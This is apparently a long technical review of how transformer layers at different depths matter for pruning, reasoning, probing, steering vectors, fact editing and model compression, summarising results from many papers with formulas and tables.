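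This gap appears even with every layer in place, so if written answers get worse after a layer is deleted, that does not by itself show that the layer specialises in writing or reasoning. Generation may just be the more sensitive test of damage anywhere in the network.

### Failing to stop, and stopping with the wrong answer

A reasoning model can also reach the right answer and then fail to finish. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) studied this in models with up to 14 billion parameters, most of them distilled from R1. It, too, concerns weight sparsity rather than layer removal.

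One study tested pruned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that the full model had solved. When the share of zeroed weights rose from 50% to 60%, unfinished answers rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60%, about 41% of the unfinished texts already contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The models then kept checking and repeating themselves until they ran out of tokens.

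Moderately pruned models still assigned a high probability to stopping in the right place when they were given a good solution. Nguyen and colleagues replayed the full model's solutions and measured the probability that each pruned model gave to the marker that ends the reasoning. At the point where the full model had stopped, the pruned 7-billion-parameter model gave the marker more than 92% at 60% sparsity, but only about 4% at 70%. When the moderately pruned model wrote its own solution, it often did not reach a point where it should stop.

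Severe layer removal seems to cause a different failure. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) removed layers from two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, without retraining. When they increased the share of layers removed from the Qwen model from 30% to 60%, its average answer to AIME problems shrank from 7,806 tokens to 1,564. It stopped more often, but with wrong answers. With 30% of its layers removed, doubling the token limit left its accuracy at about 0.4%.

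Song and Zheng also checked whether correct answers had merely become rare. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the chance that $k$ of them, drawn at random, include at least one correct answer is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 100 answers are correct, for instance, a random draw of ten includes a correct one 19% of the time. A model's coverage is the average of this probability over all problems. With half their layers removed, the Qwen and GLM models kept only 9.4% and 5.4% of their original coverage on two mathematics and two programming tests, even with up to 2,048 attempts at each mathematics problem and 512 at each programming problem. The answers that Wen and colleagues recovered with ten samples had dropped only a few places in the model's ranking, whereas most of the answers lost here had become too unlikely to recover in a practical number of attempts.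 However, Song and Zheng chose which layers to remove by their effect on perplexity, so the result is about losing depth in general, not just late layers.

### Why mathematics breaks although harder problems don't seem to use more depth

Gromov and colleagues found that GSM8K scores fell with any amount of pruning, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that arithmetic collapsed when they removed only the attention from the upper layers. Yet the depth score of Csordás and colleagues stayed flat as problems became harder, whereas we might expect models to use their late layers more on harder problems if those layers are necessary for mathematics.

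The findings conflict less than they seem to. A score that stays flat as problems get harder means that the model relies no more on later layers for hard problems than for easy ones. It may still need those layers for easy problems, and the score doesn't measure their effect on the current token.

The arithmetic tests of Shrestha and colleagues directly support the explanation that a deletion can damage basic operations that both easy and hard problems need, such as multiplying two numbers or closing a bracket. Both kinds of problem then suffer, although neither uses more depth than the other. When the operation depends on a middle layer, as in Llama, the failure is little evidence about late layers.

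One experiment indirectly supports the idea that long answers make the damage worse. Song and Zheng took programming problems that Qwen3.6 35B-A3B had solved in every attempt and split them by the length of its original answers. After they narrowed the MLPs by 30%, accuracy fell to 65.0% on the problems with shorter answers and to 29.9% on those with longer ones. Each group had only 14 problems, and the experiment removed no layers. Problems with longer answers may also be harder in other ways, so Song and Zheng do not treat length as the cause.

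Together, these pieces might explain the collapse on AIME, though this is only a reasonable conjecture. Each late layer would make a small correction to the current token, as the refinement view holds. Without that layer, the model would pick a wrong token slightly more often, and each wrong token would become part of the text it reads next. A solution of several thousand tokens could then fail even if no late layer carried out a step of the reasoning. This could be tested by running correct solutions through a model with missing late layers and measuring its error rate per token. If that rate were high enough to account for the failures in free writing, the collapse would not require any special role for late layers in reasoning. If it were too low, the model's own mistakes would have to be leading it into further ones. Similarly, the sparse models of Nguyen and colleagues recognised the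 stopping point in someone else's solution but often missed it in their own.

Another conjecture is that mathematics leaves less room for error, since a summary can be worded in many ways but a multiplication problem has only one correct answer. XSUM scores stay stable when a single layer is deleted, which fits this. But Mistral 7B kept only 6.6% of its XSUM score after losing a quarter of its layers and being fine-tuned, so flexible wording does not prevent a large drop when enough layers are removed.

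## Where to place probes, edits and steering vectors

Anyone who wants to monitor or change a model has to choose a layer. A probe reads a property from the residual stream at that layer, an edit rewrites weights there, and a steering vector adds a fixed direction to the stream while the model runs. Steering at layer $l$ changes the stream of token $t$ to

$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} + \alpha v_l$$

where $v_l$ is the vector and $\alpha$ its strength. The simplest way to find $v_l$ is to average the stream over prompts that call for some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtract the average over prompts that don't. Many researchers steer at the middle layer by default. This works for some targets and fails completely for others.

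### What depth does to an intervention

A vector added to the residual stream stays there, so it can affect the output directly through the output matrix, and it may also change what every later layer computes. A vector added after layer 5 of a 30-layer model passes through 25 more layers. One added after the last layer can only change the scores for the next token.

The more layers a vector passes through, the harder its effect is to predict. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) added a vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math 7B and measured how it changed the residual stream at later layers. One layer later, the change pointed in a similar direction for every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average change. This similarity fell with distance but stayed above 0.3, so later layers change the direction of an early intervention's effect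 without erasing it.

Adding a steering vector in a very early layer can also damage the model's text in general. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to make a model answer honestly when its prompt encouraged manipulation. In the first few layers, the vectors made both honest and manipulative answers unlikely.

The residual stream often has a larger norm in late layers, so adding the same vector changes its direction less. This may be one reason the trained honesty vectors became much longer after layer 13. A vector added late also has few attention sublayers above it to carry its effect to later tokens, which fits the weak influence on later tokens that Csordás and colleagues measured. But researchers usually add the vector again at every new token, so even a late one can shape a whole answer.

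### Readable does not mean steerable

The last layer is often a poor place to read general properties of a text, because its state is adapted to predicting the next token. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared representations from different depths on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, and found that intermediate layers often gave better results than the last one.

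A layer where a probe works well is not necessarily a good place to steer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested both on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Trained linear probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa's explanation is that a probe can find some direction that separates the classes in the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions, whether or not the model uses that direction.

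The probe's high accuracy may also partly reflect imbalanced groups. In one of the five tasks, only 10 of 433 prompts had the target answer "November". If the probe had to separate those prompts from the rest, always answering "not November" would have scored 97.7%. A comparison of layers therefore needs balanced groups or a measure that corrects for imbalance.

A probe can also detect a property after the model has stopped using it. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-Next 7B, a language model that receives an image as a series of tokens. Linear probes on these tokens could identify the pictured object at many depths. They then built 50 steering vectors from random pairs of object classes and added them to the image tokens. Steering a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", for example, produced a description of a picnic. The vectors worked best in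 early to middle layers and had less effect in later ones.

To find out why, the researchers set the stream of every image token to zero at one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it barely affected their coherence. They conclude that by then the text tokens have already picked up the relevant information from the image. The coherence score mainly reflects whether the text is well formed, so it does not prove that the descriptions were still accurate. But the weak effect of late steering is consistent with their conclusion, and so is the experiment in which Ben-Artzy and Schwartz swapped "Italy" for "France" too late to change the answer. A steering vector therefore has to be added to tokens that later layers will still read.

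How a model acquired a behaviour also affects how easily researchers can detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each set, they used several training methods but aimed for the same strength of behaviour. Tools for reading or amplifying the quirk still varied widely in how well they worked. They often did worse when the quirk had been part of the model's regular training, and much worse when the model had learned it from another model's answers. A layer that reveals a behaviour in a specially trained test model may therefore not reveal one that arose in ordinary training.

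### Editing facts: why locating them was not enough

Work on editing facts shows the same gap between finding information and changing it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three steps:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and store the states at every layer.
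2. Run it again with noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored state at one token and layer, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" found that restoring the output of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject had a strong effect. It concluded that these MLPs help the model recall facts, and introduced ROME, an editing method that changes the output matrix of one of them. After an edit, for example, the pattern for "the Space Needle" retrieves a different city.

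*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared, for individual facts, the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, and found the two almost unrelated. Some layers were better for editing than others, but the tracing results did not predict which, and edits also worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact. ROME's ability to change facts therefore does not confirm that tracing found where the model stored them.

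Tracing finds states that are enough to restore the original answer, whereas an edit only has to write a new answer strongly enough at a point where later layers can still use it. An edit may therefore work at several layers, even if the model normally retrieves the fact in only one.

### Steering whole responses

For behaviours that run through a whole response, the best results have come from early to middle layers. In *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to refuse harmful requests. They built vectors for each layer in two ways, by averaging differences in activations and by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the residual stream into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Both methods worked best at around layers 8 to 13.

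The model already refused 94% of 200 harmful requests without steering, which left little room for improvement. At layer 10, the two methods raised this to 99% and 100%. The paper mentions layer 10 when describing its search for the best steering strength, so if the other layers used the same strength, the comparison may favour layers near layer 10.

Eshuijs and colleagues found the same range for honesty, which they define as avoiding manipulation. At each layer, they trained a vector on a single example and measured how probable it made honest and manipulative responses. The vectors favoured honest responses up to layer 17 and worked best at layers 8 to 13. The model's states for honest and manipulative prompts also began to differ at about this depth. Their cosine similarity was above 0.95 up to layer 7 and fell to about 0.75 by layer 15. Steering may therefore work best after the model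 has processed the request but before it has selected a way to respond.

The agreement between these two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both used the same model. Layers 8 to 13 are about a third to half of the way up Gemma 2 2B, but neither sweep shows that the same relative depth would be right for another model.

The tutoring study *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) steered a different model, Qwen3.5 9B, towards seven teaching moves, such as giving a hint or asking students how confident they feel. It trained the vectors to favour responses that another language model had classified as the right move, and added them at every other layer from 6 to 28. It then removed the vectors from four layers at a time.

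| Vectors removed | Effect on how often the model made the intended move |
|---|---|
| Layers 6, 8, 10 and 12 | Fell for six of the seven moves |
| Layers 14, 16, 18 and 20 | Fell for three moves |
| Layers 22, 24, 26 and 28 | Fell for none and rose for one |

Because the vectors were trained together, the early ones might have produced effects that the late ones could have produced instead. To check this, Fawzi and colleagues trained new vectors on each group of layers alone. Vectors on the late layers still did much worse for most moves, while those on the early layers stayed competitive for four. The experiment used only 30 conversations and no layers above 28, but it is fairly direct evidence that late layers are a poor place to steer this kind of behaviour.

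A vector at layer 20 alone also did worse than the full set for every move, even when scaled up to match the full set's combined length. Several small vectors may disturb the residual stream less than one large one. Vectors added at early layers also pass through more layers, so the early group's advantage does not mean that the model computes its choice of teaching move at layers 6 to 12.

### Steering single words

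The middle-layer rule failed when Billa tried to change single words. The five tasks were completing a sequence (such as the months of the year), arithmetic, geography, analogies, and changing a word's form or meaning. For each task, Billa picked one target answer and computed the average stream for the prompts with that answer and for the other prompts. Billa then subtracted the second average from the first and added the difference to the streams of the other prompts. At layer 13, the middle of Gemma 2 2B, this raised the probability of the target word by 0.6 percentage points in arithmetic and left it unchanged in the other four tasks.

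To find a better layer, Billa measured the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranked the correct answer first at each layer. This share is the main part of what Billa calls a linear accessibility profile, which also records how much better a small trained network can read the answer and how strongly later layers amplify a random disturbance. In all five tasks, the lens never ranked the correct answer first at layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

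The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the probability of the target word at layers chosen in four ways. Billa did not test the layer chosen with the probe on two tasks, which had only three or four prompts with the target answer.

| Task and target word | Best of all 26 layers | Highest logit lens accuracy, last layer excluded | Layer 24, just before the last | Layer where a trained probe was most accurate |
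|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences, "November" | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| Word changes, "thin" | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 | – |
| Analogies, "dark" | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | – |
| Arithmetic, "9" | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Geography, "Spanish" | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

Another comparison in the paper gives different sizes for some of these effects, but late layers beat the middle ones there too, except in geography, where it used the last layer. The table also shows that the logit lens was hardly needed to choose a layer, since always steering at layer 24 achieved at least 79% of the best result in every task. The probe's choice of layer ranged from almost useless, for sequences, to nearly as good as the best layer, for arithmetic.

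The logit lens predicts this kind of steering well because both depend on the output matrix. If $s(h)$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream, and it changes little when $v$ is added, the vector changes the word scores directly by about

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{v\,W^{out}}{s(h)}$$

If $v\,W^{out}$ is large for "Paris", the vector raises the score of "Paris". The formula leaves out how later layers respond, so it is most accurate near the top of the stack. Such a vector in a late layer acts much like the prediction neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found there. The tuned lens, which corrects for differences between layers, is better at showing when an answer first becomes readable, but it was worse for choosing a steering layer. Steering at the layers it selected achieved 8% of the best effect for analogies and 47% for sequences, and slightly reduced the target's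 probability in arithmetic.

Billa also tested whether the lens can predict which concepts are steerable, using 24 pairs of opposing answers such as "Europe" and "Asia". Across five models, the rank correlation between peak lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored about zero on both measures. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 10%, it fell to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B but stayed above 0.8 in the other three. The prediction failed for "even" and "odd" in Gemma. The lens ranked the right word first for 26.5% of prompts, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point because the vector pointed towards unrelated words.

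In a final test on generated text, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 22 made Gemma 2 2B continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers, gave similar results at layer 13. Steering at the middle layer did not change either model's text.

Apart from chat training, this is the same model in which refusal and honesty were easiest to steer earlier, at layers 8 to 13. The steering method cannot explain the whole difference, since He and colleagues also got their refusal results with averaged differences. The target of the steering probably matters more. A tendency to refuse affects many words without specifying them, so later layers have to turn it into text. A vector for "Paris" only has to raise the score of one word, which is easiest close to the output.

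The division isn't strict, however. Billa could steer refusal in the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B from layer 8 up to the last of its 16 layers, so steering a behaviour that affects a whole response can also work beyond the middle layers. In other models, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz changed "Rome" to "Paris" by replacing the whole state of the country's name at an early layer, instead of adding an averaged direction. The failure at Gemma's middle layer therefore doesn't show that the city is determined only near the top of a model.

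### Vectors that work at almost any layer

Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one steering vector at a time in Qwen2.5-Math 7B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. At most layers, a single vector raised the average score on six sets of problems. When the models sampled their answers, no single vector did as well as vectors at all layers together.

The vectors reached similar scores in different ways. At a later layer, the effect of an early vector was nearly at right angles to the vector trained for that layer, so the early vector did not work simply by producing the later one. The effects of vectors from different layers did converge by the end of the stack, where the average changes they caused had cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The exception was the last layer's vector, whose similarity to the others was only about 0.21.

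In Qwen, the last-layer vector still closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama the word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. A late vector can thus change a long answer through a single early word, even though it has almost no direct effect on later tokens.

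Even at the best layer, steering therefore shows only that the rest of the model responds usefully to a change there, not that the computation happens there. Qwen's last layer does not solve the problem when it outputs "To", and it is implausible that most layers each contain the ability to reason. To find where a computation happens, researchers need to trace which components produce the relevant information and test what happens when those components are removed.

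### Choosing a layer in practice

The best layer varies between behaviours, so a search is more reliable than a fixed rule. But a full search takes a lot of work, because the best layer also depends on the steering strength. With 40 layers and nine strengths, there are 360 combinations, and for each one the model has to write several answers and a judge has to score them.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, found a way to narrow the search before any steering. For each behaviour, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 pairs of prompts. At the last token of the prompt, they subtracted one state from the other, scaled every difference to length 1, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of differences:

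$$A(l) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \hat{v}_{l}^{(i)} \cdot \hat{v}_{l}^{(j)}$$

Here $N$ is 500 and $\hat{v}_{l}^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th difference at layer $l$. A value near 1 means the behaviour corresponds to almost the same direction for every question. Layers with high agreement were more likely to allow strong steering, and which layers had high agreement varied by behaviour.

Robertson and colleagues then searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement, which would leave 135 of the 360 combinations in the example. Across three families of models, this cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by 39.8% on average. The narrower search largely preserved the final scores, which matters because a search that missed the best layers would have a lower best score to reach and could appear faster for that reason. Behaviours whose direction changed more from question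 to question took longer to tune and reached lower scores, though both correlations were moderate, at 0.44 and −0.46.

Taken together, the evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Decide whether the intervention should change one word or the whole response. For a single word, start in the last quarter of the stack, but below the last layer. For a whole response, start between about a quarter and two thirds of the way up. These are starting points, since they come from a handful of models.
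2. Check that later layers still read the tokens to be changed. Image tokens may stop mattering well before the end, for example, while the current token matters up to the output.
3. Rank the layers with a cheap measure. Use the agreement between differences for a behaviour and the ordinary logit lens for a single word. The accuracy of a probe is a good guide to where to monitor a property, but not to where to change it.
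4. Test the leading layers and their neighbours at several strengths. Adjacent layers can behave differently: in Qwen2.5-Math 7B, vectors at layers 23 and 24 did worse than those around them because of the normalisation in layer 25.
5. Judge the result on newly written text, and score fluency and unrelated prompts as well as the intended behaviour. In the tutoring study, relevance and fluency fell sharply once the strength exceeded 2.
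6. If one layer is not enough, spread smaller vectors over several layers and remove them in groups to see which ones are needed.
7. Compare the final choice with a plain instruction or a changed first word. If that works as well, steering may be unnecessary.

The only dependable way to choose where to edit weights is to try the edit at several depths and check that the new fact survives rewording and that neighbouring facts stay the same.

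## Which neurons and layers to keep when a model is compressed

Developers compress a model to save memory and computing time, usually with a fixed target, such as removing a quarter of its weights. Deleting whole late layers often preserves MMLU scores but makes the model worse at written mathematics, so it is risky to take most of that quarter from late layers on the assumption that they only refine a prediction. Developers can also keep every layer and make some narrower by removing neurons, because a layer that the model can't do without may still contain many neurons that do nothing.

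### Layers, neurons and single weights

Most current models use a gated MLP, in which two matrices read the residual stream and a third writes back to it. *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \left(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{gate}) \odot xW_{up}\right)W_{down}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Each entry of the vector in brackets is a neuron. Removing it deletes one column from each of the first two matrices and one row from the third.

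Because each neuron adds its own vector to the residual stream, removing one leaves the others in that layer as they were.

Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. Deleting one layer removes its 14,336 neurons and its attention. Removing 448 neurons from every layer removes the same number in total, but leaves each layer with 97% of its neurons and all of its attention.

Narrowing seems to disturb long reasoning less than deletion does. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) compared several kinds of cut in Qwen3 14B, using the full model's solutions to AIME problems. At every size of cut, narrowing the MLPs in all 40 layers changed the model's final states less than deleting the sublayers with the lowest block influence. It also changed them less than narrowing the attention. But these changes were measured while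 the model read a correct solution, so they leave out the errors that would build up if the narrowed model wrote its own.

The most fine-grained pruning sets single weights to zero, as Wen and colleagues did with WANDA. A neuron can then stay in the model with only some of its inputs. The matrices keep their shape, so the model usually runs faster only with software written for sparse matrices. A 25% cut can therefore mean removing a quarter of the layers, narrowing every layer, or setting a quarter of the weights to zero, and results for one of these don't carry over to the others.

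### Setting a budget for each layer

A uniform budget removes the same share of neurons from every layer. *SPQ* (2026) describes a simple alternative, which cuts most where neurons are least active:

1. Run the model on a sample of text and record the average size of each neuron's activation.
2. Average these values over all the neurons in layer $l$ to get $a_l$.
3. Rescale the layer averages so that the least active layer gets 0 and the most active gets 1:

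$$n_l = \frac{a_l - a_{min}}{a_{max} - a_{min}}$$

4. Choose a smallest and a largest cut, $r_{min}$ and $r_{max}$, and set the share of neurons to remove from each layer:

$$r_l = r_{min} + (1 - n_l)(r_{max} - r_{min})$$

Suppose three layers have average activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the cuts may range from 10% to 40%. The layers then lose 40%, 25% and 10% of their neurons, or 25% overall. If the second layer's average were 0.3, it would lose 35%, and the overall cut would rise to 28%. To compare this method fairly with a uniform budget, a developer would have to adjust the limits until both remove the same number of neurons.

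The method's weakness is that activation size is a poor measure of a neuron's importance. Doubling a column of $W_{up}$ and halving the matching row of $W_{down}$ doubles a neuron's activation without changing the model's output. If every neuron in a layer were rescaled this way, the layer's activations would double and the method would remove fewer of its neurons.

Choosing which neurons to remove within a layer raises a similar problem. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) averages each neuron's absolute activation over a whole prompt, which it describes as a practical compromise that is less detailed than keeping a value for each token. Gurnee and colleagues found some neurons that respond only to years. Such a neuron would have a low average on most prompts but might still determine the answer to a question about a date.

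Attribution methods estimate how much each neuron contributes to a particular prediction. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, applied one such method to yes-or-no questions and counted the neurons whose contribution exceeded 80% of the largest in their layer. Llama 2 7B had 66 such neurons in the first layer, 1,198 in the middle one and 16 in the last. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B also had by far the fewest in the last layer.

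Because the threshold depends on the strongest neuron in the same layer, a low count in the last layer shows that a few neurons dominate there, not that the layer is unimportant. A developer might be able to narrow that layer a lot by keeping the right neurons, but answering "True" or "False" uses very little of the vocabulary, and other tasks would probably need different neurons.

### Training with capacity moved between depths

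A pruned model is limited to what is left of a network trained at full size. Training from scratch avoids this problem and shows more directly where neurons are useful. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) removed the MLPs from some layers and widened the remaining ones to keep the total number of parameters the same. They kept attention in every layer and placed the widened MLPs in the first, middle or final part of the stack.

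The table shows the average relative improvement over a standard model when 70% of the layers had MLPs. In a 40-layer model, "middle 70%" means that the first six and last six layers had no MLPs.

| Model | First 70% | Middle 70% | Final 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 million parameters, 12 layers | at most 1.37% | 3.78% | 1.94% |
| 570 million, 24 layers | at most 0.12% | 1.81% | 0.12% |
| 570 million, 40 layers | 2.35% | 3.36% | at most 2.15% |
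| 1.2 billion, 40 layers | 0.69% | 1.29% | 0.52% |

The middle was the best of the three positions in every row, but the gains were small. A relative improvement of 1.29% would raise a score of 50% to only 50.6%. The gains also varied in ways that look like noise. In the 24-layer model, the gain was 1.81% with MLPs in the middle 70% of layers but 0.26% with MLPs in the middle 90%. Putting all the MLPs in 10–30% of the layers usually made the model worse than the standard one.

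These results give little reason to favour early layers over late ones. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, leaving the MLPs out of the last 12 layers worked about as well on average as leaving them out of the first 12. The exception was text prediction, where perplexity on Wikipedia text improved by 0.3% without the late MLPs and got 1.7% worse without the early ones.

Ikeda and colleagues also computed an importance score for each layer, which was highest around the middle. For each design, they divided the loss in performance equally among the layers without MLPs. A layer's score was its average share across all the designs in which it had no MLP. This procedure favours the middle layers, so the direct comparisons in the table are better evidence. A middle layer lacks an MLP only in designs that concentrate the MLPs in half of the layers or fewer, and most of those designs perform badly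 for that reason alone. The layers at the ends also lack MLPs in the more successful designs, which lowers their scores.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues similarly propose that compression should preserve the most synergistic attention heads, which are mostly in the middle layers. None of this evidence includes long written answers from a model whose capacity has been moved, so it applies mainly to text prediction, short answers and multiple choice.

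### Idle neurons in essential layers

Meta's OPT models are the main complication for any rule based on depth. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) recorded which neurons became active on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia, legal documents and code. In the largest model (66 billion parameters), more than 70% of the neurons in some layers never became active. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the model, where deleting a whole layer tends to do the most harm.

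OPT uses the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into exactly zero. A dead neuron therefore adds nothing to the residual stream on any of these texts. If 7,000 of a layer's 10,000 neurons are dead, a developer can remove all 7,000 without changing the model's output on these texts, but deleting the whole layer also removes its attention and the 3,000 neurons that work.

Those working neurons can be hard to replace. Many in OPT's early layers detect a particular token or a few variants of one word. In the 66-billion-parameter model, each layer had detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered more than 10,000, and each new layer detected mostly tokens that earlier layers had not. Removing a layer would therefore remove detectors that no other layer has.

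Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have more neurons than they need because they represent a limited number of simple patterns, such as words and short phrases. Later layers represent far more meanings than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent many of them. However, some of the "dead" neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A developer who removes them could make the model worse at handling an unusual language or file format without seeing a change in ordinary tests.

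Most newer models have far fewer dead neurons. Singh and Sajjad counted a neuron as dead in OPT if its activation was always zero, and in the other models if it always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama 2 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
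| Mistral 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that SiLU is the reason. Phi-2 shows that a smooth function is not enough, since it uses GELU, which is also smooth and has almost the same shape as SiLU. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models also have gated MLPs, which OPT and Phi-2 lack, so the gate could be responsible instead. A neuron counts as alive if even one activation falls outside the band, so a low count of dead neurons doesn't mean that every neuron is useful.

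It is also harder to tell whether a neuron is off with activation functions like SiLU, which gives small negative values for moderately negative inputs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron whose small negative activation strengthens a weak trace of the word "again". Treating every negative activation as zero would miss this effect.

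The training method also matters. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, a recent method for turning gradients into weight updates. Under Muon, a neuron that receives small gradients also tends to receive small updates, so it may never recover. In Rnj-1, a gated model with 8.3 billion parameters trained with Muon, they found that about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons (1.1%) had both weak learning signals and weak activations, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, another model trained with Muon, 28.6% of the neurons in the first layer met the same criteria.

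Almost all of these neurons were inactive on web text, mathematics and code alike, so they are unlikely to be specialized for one of those subjects. Dewulf and colleagues call the check preliminary because they could not follow either model through training. It still shows that a gated MLP can have dead neurons, and that they are again concentrated in the early layers.

### Spreading removals across groups of similar layers

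Developers who remove whole layers can also spread the cuts across the model instead of taking them all from one region. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) first measure the cosine similarity between the streams entering every pair of layers. The average is about 0.45 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.62 in Qwen3 8B, so the streams entering distant layers are more alike in the Qwen model.

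Their method then divides the layers into two to four groups with similar streams, using more groups when the average similarity is high. It removes the layer in each group that is most similar to the others, but always keeps the model's first and last layers. If it still has layers to remove, it repeatedly removes one from the group whose remaining layers are most alike.

The table compares this method with removing the layers that have the lowest block influence, without retraining. Perplexity is an average over three text collections, and accuracy is an average over nine multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score about 36%.

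| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity, lowest influence | Perplexity, grouped | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, lowest influence | Accuracy, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 32 | 67.2 | 42.0 | 67.8% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7 of 32 | 30.0 | 24.8 | 66.2% | 58.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 of 36 | 262.7 | 27.9 | 68.1% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11 of 40 | 276.5 | 37.4 | 71.2% | 50.5% | 52.8% |
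| Mistral Nemo 12B | 11 of 40 | 357.9 | 50.9 | 69.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% |

Spreading the removals greatly reduced the damage to text prediction in several models but raised accuracy much less. Most of the removed layers were still late ones. The method removed layers 10 and 22 to 27 in Llama, and layers 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32 in Qwen3 8B. Without the step of first taking one layer from each group, perplexity on web text in Qwen3 8B rose from 27.4 to 60.9.

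An older method, Shortened LLaMA, removed mostly middle layers from the same Llama model. It had lower perplexity (18.6) but also lower accuracy (49.4%). Su and colleagues found the same trade-off when they chose layers by perplexity. Yun and colleagues did not test written mathematics, so we can't tell from their results whether spreading the cuts protects it. They also set the number of groups after comparing settings on the same models and tests, although their rule later picked the best setting for Gemma 2 9B, which they had held back.

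### Damage and recovery in a very small model

A layer might be easy to repair even if damaging it severely harms the model. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, tested this in SmolLM2, a small model with 30 layers and 135 million parameters. He replaced each layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights and measured perplexity on ten sentences. Damaging layer 11 (counting from zero) raised perplexity more than 600-fold, while damaging layers 12 to 22 raised it by at most 28%. Damaging layers 24, 27 and 28 roughly doubled or tripled it.

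He then added random noise to the weights of 13 layers, one at a time, and retrained only the damaged layer for up to 200 steps. Retraining layer 11 lowered the model's perplexity from 4,323 to 176, still far above the intact model's 22.6. Noise in layers 24 and 27 did little harm, and perplexity ended below 20 after retraining. If larger models behaved the same way, some late layers would be important but easy to heal after a cut, which would fit the success of healing on multiple-choice tests.

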